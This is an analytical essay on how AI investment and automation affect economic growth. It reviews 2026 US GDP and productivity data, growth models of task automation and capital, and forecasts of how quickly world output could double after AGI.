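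Data centres have clearly raised American growth in 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and higher investment was one of the main reasons, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4 percent. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), which uses the earlier figures, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. But chip imports also surged, and home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent as data centres competed with it for resources.

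Economists disagree about how much AI investment has added to American growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that it added about 1.3 percentage points recently, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that it had added "basically zero" in 2025, because so much of the equipment was imported. An often-repeated calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure doesn't subtract imports and includes much spending unrelated to AI.

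None of these estimates accounts for what would have happened without the AI boom. Some of the money and many of the electricians would have gone into other projects, including houses. Part of the extra spending has also gone into higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that prices for memory chips and other things data centres need have risen enough to raise U.S. inflation.

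Subtracting imports matters much less for world output. A chip subtracted as an import in the American figure is added as an export in Taiwan's, so the world total includes the full cost of the data centre. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8 percent in 2025, largely because of demand for AI equipment. But the United States produces a quarter of world output, so an effect of 1.3 points there would add only about a third of a point to world growth.

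Building data centres adds to growth only while spending on them keeps increasing. If companies invest the same amount as last year, that investment adds nothing to growth, however large it is. Suppose AI investment starts at 2 percent of a country's GDP. To add one percentage point to growth every year, it would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP each year, and after ten years it would equal about 12 percent of the country's starting GDP. Total investment worldwide is only about a quarter of output. Companies would keep increasing spending at that pace only if AI earned enough to pay for it, which depends on how much it helps its users.

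Slok's views illustrate the difference between building AI and using it. He credits AI investment with 1.3 points of growth but said in February 2026 that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", with no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation. He has since said that the cost of using AI is reducing profit margins at some companies. A company's subscription to an AI service is a business cost, like electricity. It adds to the AI provider's contribution to GDP but subtracts the same amount from the customer's, unless the customer produces more or saves on something else.

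### The official productivity figures

American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of productivity growth a month earlier was 3.6 percent. Annual rates exaggerate short-term movements because they extend one quarter's growth over a full year.

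| Period | Growth of output per hour, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown faster in this decade than in the 2010s, but the recent rate is close to the average since the Second World War and well below that of 1995–2004. Manufacturing has not shared in the improvement. Its output per hour fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019.

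Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, finds in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in 2005–22. More capital per worker and more intense use of staff and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly twice as much as in 2005–22. They explain about 0.6 points of the one-point increase. TFP grew by 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5 percent but below the 2 percent of 1996–2004.

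Some of that additional capital is AI equipment, so AI investment has probably raised measured productivity already. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm GSFM, argues that AI investment accounts for much of the recent strength in productivity, since it increases output while requiring few hours of work. The argument applies only to the part of that investment produced in the United States, because imported chips don't add to American output. More intense use of staff and equipment is also likely to be temporary, because firms can't keep increasing it indefinitely.

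If AI caused the whole improvement in TFP, it would be adding 0.2 points a year, which is at the bottom of the 0.2 to 0.35 point range calculated from working hours and experiments. The match is not strong evidence, since TFP growth could easily differ by 0.2 points between two periods for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Have the gains begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the productivity J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, yet forecasts based on early data suggested that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Such strong growth with so few extra workers implied a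 sharp rise in productivity. Brynjolfsson put the increase at about 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

Later data weakened this case. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown 2026) shows growth at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, 3.5 points lower than the forecasts. Output at the end of the year was therefore almost 1 percent lower than Brynjolfsson had reason to expect. A federal government shutdown that autumn caused part of the shortfall, and the usual productivity figures leave out government, so his estimate for 2025 may have been too high by less than 1 percent.

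The J-curve model does not easily explain a harvest in 2025 or 2026, because its upswing comes only once investment slows. Spending on computers was still growing at more than 30 percent a year in late 2026, so American firms should still be creating many assets that the statistics miss. AI could already be raising productivity, but then the true gain would be larger than the official one, and the harvest would still be to come.

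Carollo and colleagues, in a paper the Federal Reserve published in November 2026, conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They therefore disagree with Brynjolfsson mostly about whether those effects had begun by mid-2026, when Carollo's team completed most of its analysis.

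Chad Syverson, who also worked on the J-curve, examined the timing of the US productivity acceleration in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) and concluded that AI was probably not its only initial cause. After the distortions of the pandemic, productivity grew about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. AI investment was then still small relative to the economy. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which could have moved workers into more productive firms. Syverson adds that AI could have started to contribute since.

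If AI caused productivity growth to speed up, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson tested this by comparing each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI did tend to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing improved a lot while using little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the strength of the relationship, but Syverson warns against dropping a sector from such a small group because it doesn't fit.

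Li ran a similar comparison of later years, 2024 and 2025, against a 2006–19 baseline. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth than it had before the pandemic.

The information sector, which includes software publishing, looks better on other measures. Its output per hour has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Li's measure weights each sector by its size, so a sector that raises output while cutting jobs can improve greatly without adding much to the national figure. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics saw this pattern in information and communication technology in the third quarter of 2025, and concluded that AI was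 making a large contribution. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which could explain some of the job cuts, though Brown points out that the cuts continued after business was booming again.

The evidence favours the Federal Reserve paper's account of how the pickup started. A gain from AI among software companies since about 2025 is still plausible, because programmers use AI heavily and their employers face few outside delays. In the rest of the economy, nobody has yet separated the effect of using AI from the effects of more equipment, busier workers and a strong labour market.

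### How large an effect would stand out

Economists can take years to recognise a lasting change in productivity growth. In May 2026, John Williams, president of the New York Fed, noted in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that American productivity growth over a year has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent, with an average of just over 2 percent. Growth rates in the long fast and slow periods differ by only about 1.5 percentage points, so normal swings can easily hide a change from one to the other. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the White House's economic advisers lowered their estimates only gradually and did not make a large cut until 1979. Professional forecasters also took several years to recognise the acceleration of the mid-1990s and the slowdown that followed.

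Data revisions add to the uncertainty. Daly recalls that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, although revisions showed that the acceleration had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suspected that the official numbers were wrong because they did not fit what companies were telling him about computers.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the time needed. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, which is roughly in keeping with the range Williams gives. Averaging over several years reduces the error in proportion to the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, a change stands out when it is twice as large as that error:

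years of data needed = (2 × 1.5 / rise in yearly growth)²

| Lasting rise in productivity growth (percentage points a year) | Years needed | When it would stand out if it began in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 2124 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2060 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 2033 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2028 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 2025 |

The formula treats each year as independent, which makes the waits too long if weak years tend to follow strong ones. It also treats the earlier trend as known, which makes the waits too short. Still, the result for 1.5 points is close to what happened in the 1990s, when forecasters took several years to accept an acceleration of about that size.

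National productivity figures therefore can't confirm or rule out the 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points a year that the experiments suggest. Economists will have to look for an effect of that size in particular industries and firms, where it should be more concentrated. The national figures are more informative about large effects. If output per hour would otherwise have grown as slowly as in the 2010s, and AI had added three points a year since the start of 2025, it would have been growing by about 4.5 percent a year. It grew by 2.4 percent in the latest year. One strong quarter does not change this, since the last quarter with faster growth, in 2020, was the result of pandemic disruption.

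For world output to double in ten years, annual growth would have to be about four percentage points higher than the IMF expects for 2026. If American growth rose by that much and hours worked stayed on trend, the change would stand out from normal variation within about a year.

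## What growth models say about the time from automation to doubled output

Four years of data cannot show how much AI will eventually affect growth, so economists use models to explore the possibilities. The results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 30 percent a year. The models differ mainly in how many tasks AI automates, how quickly it does so, and whether the tasks left to people limit overall growth.

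### The share of tasks and the saving on each

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) but reached very different answers.

The formula adds up cost savings. If AI makes a group of tasks 20 percent cheaper, and those tasks account for 5 percent of all spending, the economy saves 1 percent and TFP rises by about 1 percent. In practice the calculation needs four inputs:

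gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth doing with AI × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

| Input, over ten years | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 6.8% |

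Each input differs between the two forecasts by at most a factor of three, but multiplying the inputs together makes the second forecast almost ten times the first. If AI added these gains evenly over ten years and then continued at the same pace, Acemoglu's figure would bring the next doubling of world output forward by about six months, from 22.7 years to 22.2, and Aghion and Bunel's would bring it forward by four years.

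Acemoglu's second input is now the most outdated. It came from a study of what computer vision cost at the time, and the price of AI at a fixed quality has since fallen many times over. Cost alone no longer explains why firms would leave three-quarters of the suitable tasks to people, though unreliable answers or legal liability still might.

The formula also has limits that better inputs would not remove. It leaves out new products and faster research, and it is accurate only when the savings are small. Once a large part of the economy's work becomes almost free, the result depends on how much people still need the rest.

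### When some tasks stay expensive

A bottleneck is a task or input that stays scarce and limits output while everything else becomes cheap. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. As σ rises toward 1, buyers can more easily switch to whatever has become cheap.

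A simple economy in which labour does all the work shows the effect.

1. AI makes tasks that account for a share s of spending free.
2. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones.
3. The free tasks drop out of the cost of a unit of output, which falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)) of its old level.
4. Wages are the only income, and they now buy more, so output rises in proportion:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

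| Share of spending that becomes free | Output at σ = 0 (start = 1) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

Output doubles when things that account for about 29 percent of spending become free at σ = 0.5, or 50 percent at σ = 0. For example, in the second case, if half the workers make left shoes and half make right shoes, and machines start making left shoes for free, all the workers can make right shoes and the country has twice as many pairs.

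The gain depends on people changing jobs. If the makers of left shoes stayed unemployed, the country would have as many pairs as before. At σ = 0.5, freeing 29 percent of spending would raise output by only 41 percent until the displaced workers found other work. Retraining and job searches can therefore delay a doubling by years after AI has automated enough tasks to make it possible.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) look for evidence of bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in the history of American automation. They estimate the share of tasks machines performed in several sectors at different dates, partly by asking ChatGPT, and combine this with official figures on output and incomes. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

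In their account, a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. Gains come later, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have. If tasks that make up a tenth of spending moved to machines whose productivity grew 3 percentage points a year faster, annual growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. As those tasks became cheaper, their share of spending would shrink, and further improvement would add less to growth.

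According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti's model puts output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that its main parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. This objection is strongest against the model's numbers, because AI at a fixed quality is getting cheaper far faster than 3 percent a year, and a general system could take over many kinds of task at once, which no machine in the historical data could do. But weak links limit output whichever technology does the automating. At σ = 0.5, a task whose share of spending falls from a tenth to zero can raise output by at most 23 percent, however quickly its price falls.

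The value of σ matters a great deal, but economists do not know it well. The common choice of 0.5 comes from one estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5.

The economist William Baumol observed that activities with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller share of spending, while those that improve slowly become a larger share. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and show that growth can remain ordinary and stable even when production is almost fully automated. In their model, essential activities that are hard to improve limit growth.

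### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents much faster scenarios than the weak-links paper, which Charles Jones also co-wrote. The scenarios cover American output, wages and jobs from 2026 to 2030, with σ set at 0.5. They assume that AI can affect only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers.

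Anthropic published the paper in September 2026 through The Anthropic Institute. The company benefits when people expect large effects from AI, and it used Claude usage records to estimate how many tasks AI affects today. But Korinek and colleagues list every input and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own numbers.

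The growth rates below come from *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy.

| Start of 2030, United States | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI or hand to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
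| Part of it that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Years for GDP to double from mid-2026 if that growth continued | 29 | 14 | 6 |

Without AI, American GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year and takes 35 years to double. The last row extends the scenarios past 2030. Korinek and colleagues avoid doing this, mainly because their scenarios leave out robots. The row also covers only the United States, so even in the extreme case, world output would double in six years only if other large economies kept pace.

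The scenarios differ most in how fast AI use spreads. In mid-2026, AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach the levels in the table by the start of 2030, this share would have to multiply by 1.4 each year in the modest scenario, by 1.9 in the substantial one and by 2.4 in the extreme one.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising. Unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs. In a survey of 10,980 American adults for the same paper, the median answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

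### Why capital sets the pace

The first step of the calculation is the formula that Acemoglu used. In the substantial scenario:

gain in TFP ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Combining labour's share of income, the share of tasks AI affects, the share of that work it is used for, and the logarithm of the cost saving gives a gain of about 3 percent, but GDP rises by 8.3 percent. Most of the rest comes from extra capital. When AI does a task without a worker, the firm needs chips and data centres instead, and the worker can produce something else. The capital stock becomes about 14 percent larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for roughly five of the 8.3 percentage points.

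The result therefore depends on how fast companies can add capital. In the main version of the model, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. The table shows solutions to the model's equations with a slower response and with an unlimited one. To isolate the effect of capital, these calculations assume that displaced workers find new jobs at once, so the middle row is higher than the published figures of 8.3 and 32 percent.

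| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 3% | 9% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 11% | 58% |

In the extreme scenario, slower capital supply removes about a third of the gain. It also makes average wages fall by about 14 percent instead of rising by about 6 percent, because AI competes with workers for tasks while the owners of scarce capital receive most of the proceeds. The difference between 43 percent and the published 32 percent comes from slow job changes. Unemployment in the published version reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers.

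The extreme scenario requires an investment boom with no American precedent. In this scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, which in the model implies a capital stock about 56 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Companies would have to add this extra capital, worth nearly two years of GDP, in three and a half years. The United States normally invests about a fifth of its GDP each year, much of it to replace worn-out capital.

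Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main setting assumes more capital than five years of saving at past rates would supply. They defend this by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. Chips also improve quickly, so computing power can grow much faster than spending on it, but power stations and buildings do not improve in that way. The model treats chips, power stations and buildings as a single kind of capital, which probably makes the extreme scenario look easier to reach than it is.

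Even if AI did all cognitive work for free, the rise in output would depend on capital. With the model's shares and σ = 0.5, output would roughly double if the rest of the capital stock stayed the same and every displaced worker moved to a physical or personal job. If companies could also add all the buildings, machines and vehicles those workers needed, output would rise about sevenfold.

### When machines can replace every worker

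Growth becomes explosive in models that remove the last limit on the supply of labour. A standard equation for output is:

output = A × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

With technology held fixed, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 percent, because each worker can use only so many machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. People have never been able to expand the workforce just by investing more, so labour has always limited growth. If AI and robots could do every job, factories could in effect manufacture workers, and a country could reinvest its output in both capital and labour.

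Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three sources of explosive growth in such an economy:

- a larger AI workforce also makes more discoveries, so doubling every input more than doubles output;
- the number of AI workers can rise much faster than any human population;
- rapid automation packs a large one-off gain into a few years.

They also examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the pace of automation and the difficulty of getting AI to do what its developers intend. They conclude that none of these decisively rules out explosive growth, and that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold. These conclusions are about what is possible, so explosive growth could still be unlikely.

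The size of the AI workforce matters as much as its ability. The economist Tom Cunningham has used the example of 100 million AGIs (artificial general intelligences), meaning AIs that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Suppose they all worked in the United States, which has about 170 million workers, and could also do physical jobs. If each did the work of one person and the capital stock stayed the same, output would rise by 32 percent according to the equation above. Doubling output would take about 370 million AGIs.

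But if each AGI worked every hour of the year, 100 million could supply as many hours as nearly 500 million people, and US output would more than double. Current trends in chips and algorithms also suggest that AI work could increase 7.5-fold a year, which would turn 100 million AGIs into 750 million a year later. The same calculation gives a much smaller percentage increase for world output, because the world's workforce is more than 20 times as large as America's.

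Once machines do all the work, a simple equation gives the growth rate:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

The US now produces about 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and about 5 percent of its capital wears out annually. If machines replaced workers but these ratios stayed the same, investing a quarter of output, roughly the world average, would produce growth of only about 2 percent a year. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for fast growth; the machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce.

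| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output needed per dollar of capital, investing 25% | The same, investing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 10 years | $0.49 | $0.31 |
| 14.9% | 5 years | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $1.40 | $0.88 |

An economy that invested as heavily as China did during its boom could double its output in ten years with capital hardly more productive than today's. Doubling in five years would require capital to produce nearly twice as much per dollar as it does now. A chip that does a lawyer's work could easily be that productive, but much of the capital stock is homes, roads and power lines, which would still be expensive.

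The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption reverses these models' long-run predictions. Growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate if doubling all the machines slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates without limit if it slightly more than doubles output. The objection is a good reason to distrust predictions of unlimited growth, but it matters much less for a single doubling. If doubling capital raised output by 87 percent instead of 100, output per dollar of capital would fall by only about 7 percent during that doubling, and growth would still be fast when it ended.

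Growth can also speed up well before AI automates every task. Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in computing power to the automation of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that yearly growth in the model's default simulation may pass 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. The researchers were surprised by how early growth accelerated.

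The bottleneck formula makes GATE's fast growth less surprising. At σ = 0.5, output doubles when tasks that account for about 30 percent of spending become free. Growth would average 19 percent a year if that took four years, and 2.3 percent if it took 30. The same amount of automation can therefore produce explosive or ordinary growth depending on how long it takes, and GATE produces fast growth largely because automation in the model is fast.

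### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) make the fullest recent case against such rapid growth, though they expect a great deal from AI. They agree that standard theory allows output to double every year, but they think growth above 10 percent in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, and they have bet money against very fast American growth.

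That baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a year is itself a bold prediction. Output would double in 14 to 18 years, about half the time it takes at the 2 percent typical of rich countries. Moll and Imas advise people to imagine how rich a country will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

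They argue that double-digit growth requires all of these conditions:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

#### Automation across the economy

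Surveys and company data support their doubts about speed, since Anthropic estimates that people used AI for only about 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026. But the condition is stricter than the models require. Growth passes 20 percent in GATE with 30 percent of tasks automated, and reaches 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario with AI doing 30 percent of all work and no robots. AI would need to spread very quickly through offices, but building sites and kitchens could remain unautomated for several years.

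Automating physical work matters more for sustaining fast growth, because once there was no cognitive work left to automate, the remaining jobs would become the bottleneck. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has the best analysis of robots' effect on growth. Once machines do the work of people, growth is limited by how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. This rate can be calculated for existing production methods using government tables of what each industry buys from every other.

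This answers the objection that people will always limit how fast output grows, but it assumes that robots already do all the work. Manufacturers would first have to design good enough robots and then build a great many of them with human labour. That first stage may take longer than any later step towards doubled output.

#### Spending on what AI automates

According to Moll and Imas, messy jobs, services in which customers value the relationship with a person, and scarce physical inputs could keep a large share of spending. If the automated half of the economy grew by 20 percent a year and the other half did not grow, total output would grow by 10 percent a year at first. If 80 percent of spending then came to go to the part that AI could not improve, growth would fall to 4 percent.

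However, the first doubling may come before the shift in spending has gone far. Output can double at σ = 0.5 even when 70 percent of the original spending is on things AI cannot produce, as long as displaced workers can move into producing them. Some human work is also not strictly a bottleneck. People may always want live musicians, but a shortage of musicians would not stop a car factory from doubling its output. Scarce land, minerals and electricity are more plausible bottlenecks because the factory needs them.

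The way statisticians measure output adds to the problem, because they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. A service that becomes nearly free soon counts for little, even if people use a thousand times as much of it. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, goes further and says that "real GDP is not a quantity", because the arrival of new goods changes what people want from their wealth. AI could therefore make people much better off without doubling GDP.

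#### Buyers and investors

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass-market production must decline after full automation because workers are also the customers. This worry is reasonable, because in Anthropic's extreme scenario labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by 32 percent. Total wages end up about 1 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while income from capital rises by more than 80 percent.

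All of the extra spending would therefore have to come from owners of capital, or from governments that tax them. Owners already spend much of their money on new equipment, and in a fully automated economy they could keep investing in machines that make more machines. Output would then grow quickly even if ordinary households bought no more than before. But owners would keep investing only while they expected to sell something eventually. If they held on to their profits instead of spending or investing them, the economy could have a recession in the middle of a technological boom. Korinek and colleagues don't model this possibility, so their results can't be used to judge how serious the danger is.

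The Bennett School article makes a related criticism of the scenarios and of most economic research on AI, arguing that economists ask how much AI will raise productivity but rarely what people will want the extra productivity for. Office software that works twice as fast does little for someone who needs a home or a nurse. New medicines or cheaper housing would be easier to sell, and both depend on work outside the cognitive occupations.

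#### Cyber incidents

AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do very large damage, repeatedly, to keep a fast-growing economy's growth below 10 percent a year. An incident that cost 1 percent of a year's output would set back an economy growing at 10 percent a year by about five weeks. Halving that growth rate would take new losses equal to about 5 percent of output every year. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses. A more serious possibility is that fear of attacks makes banks, hospitals and power companies reluctant to give AI systems control of anything important, which would slow automation even if few attacks succeeded.

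#### Research that AI carries out

Research usually becomes harder as knowledge grows. In the Anthropic model, permanently doubling research resources raises the stock of ideas by only 27 percent, and the increase takes decades. In the extreme scenario, AI enriches the economy enough to raise research spending by about a third, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been.

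*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument for a larger effect. Its model divides research into sectors that help one another. For example, better chips make it cheaper to train AI, and better AI helps engineers design chips. As AI takes over more research tasks, discoveries in one sector do more to speed up research in the others, and the extra research can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper derives the condition under which growth then keeps accelerating.

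Korinek worked on both papers. He and his co-authors say that the Anthropic model probably understates the effect of research, because discoveries in the model do not make AI better at automating work. Even so, experiments in medicine, materials and manufacturing take time that more reasoning cannot eliminate. A feedback loop confined to software could produce remarkable AI systems within a year or two, but the rest of the economy would still have to build, test and install what those systems designed.

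The Anthropic model also shows that one of the five conditions, explosive research, is unnecessary for a single doubling. In the extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research, because AI takes over a large amount of work quickly and companies supply enough capital. Explosive research would matter for sustaining such growth after the easily automated work had run out. Double-digit growth for a few years would be enough for one doubling, and it depends mainly on the first three conditions.

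## Forecasts and bets on the lag

Growth models show what would make output double quickly, but most do not estimate how likely that is. Some forecasters have tried to. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the typical user expects extremely fast growth within about four years of AGI. Economists in a 2026 survey expected American output to take about 20 years to double even if AI outperformed people at most tasks by 2030.

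### Metaculus forecasts

The most direct forecast of the lag is Metaculus' question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021). Metaculus measures the lag from the development of AGI to the first year in which world output is 25 percent higher than in any earlier year. In July 2026 the median answer was about 3.4 years.

| Metaculus question | Median answer or probability | Forecasters |
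|---|---|---|
| Years from AGI until output is 25% above every earlier year | 3.4 years | 69 |
| Yearly growth of world output five years after AGI | 8.6% | 33 |
| Growth of at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | 174 |
| First year in which output is 30% above every earlier year | 2055 | 114 |
| Output doubles within some four-year period before 2050 | 43% | 92 |
| An eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one | 61% | 45 |
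| A four-year doubling comes before a one-year one | 57% | 221 |

Apart from the first, these figures mostly date from between April and October 2025.

At 25 percent annual growth, world output would double in 3.1 years. If growth rose steadily from 3 percent when AGI arrived to 25 percent in the fourth year and then stayed there, output would double about 4.4 years after AGI. If growth instead stayed at 3 percent for three years and then jumped to 25 percent, doubling would take 5.7 years. The median answer therefore implies a lag of roughly four to six years from AGI to doubled output.

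Individual answers vary widely. With 65 forecasters, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.9 years after it. A boom could come before AGI if less general systems automated enough work. Forecasts of a boom before AGI may also reflect a demanding definition of AGI. Someone who requires AGI to be able to control robots will expect a shorter lag than someone who would accept a very good chatbot.

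Other forecasts on the site suggest a longer lag. Growth of 8.6 percent a year would double output in 8.4 years. Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020) has a median forecast of $166 trillion for world output in the year of AGI, and a related question puts output per person at $30,400 five years later. If both figures use the same prices and the world has about 8.5 billion people, output would grow by 55 percent in those five years and double in about eight. But only 17 people had answered the question about output per person.

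The wording and the mix of forecasters also affect the results. The first question implies a 75 percent chance of a year with 25 percent growth within about 14 years of AGI. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) puts the chance of 30 percent growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI at only 58 percent. The higher growth threshold probably explains only part of that gap.

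Two Metaculus questions concern whether world output will complete a slower doubling before a faster one. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) uses Paul Christiano's test of a slow takeoff, and *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) applies the same idea to longer periods. Forecasters think a gradual acceleration is slightly more likely than a sudden one.

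Those probabilities are hard to reconcile with the answers to *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), where forecasters gave a four-year doubling before 2050 a 43 percent chance. Christiano's slow takeoff requires such a doubling, so its chance of happening by 2050 can be at most 43 percent. Forecasters who answered 57 percent were probably assuming that very fast growth would come eventually and judging only how it would begin.

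Metaculus scores forecasters once the answer is known, which could take decades for these questions. The first question can resolve as late as 2200. People who choose to answer questions about AGI are also likely to take AGI more seriously than most. The 3.4-year figure is therefore useful mainly as a record of what several dozen interested people expect.

### Economists' forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

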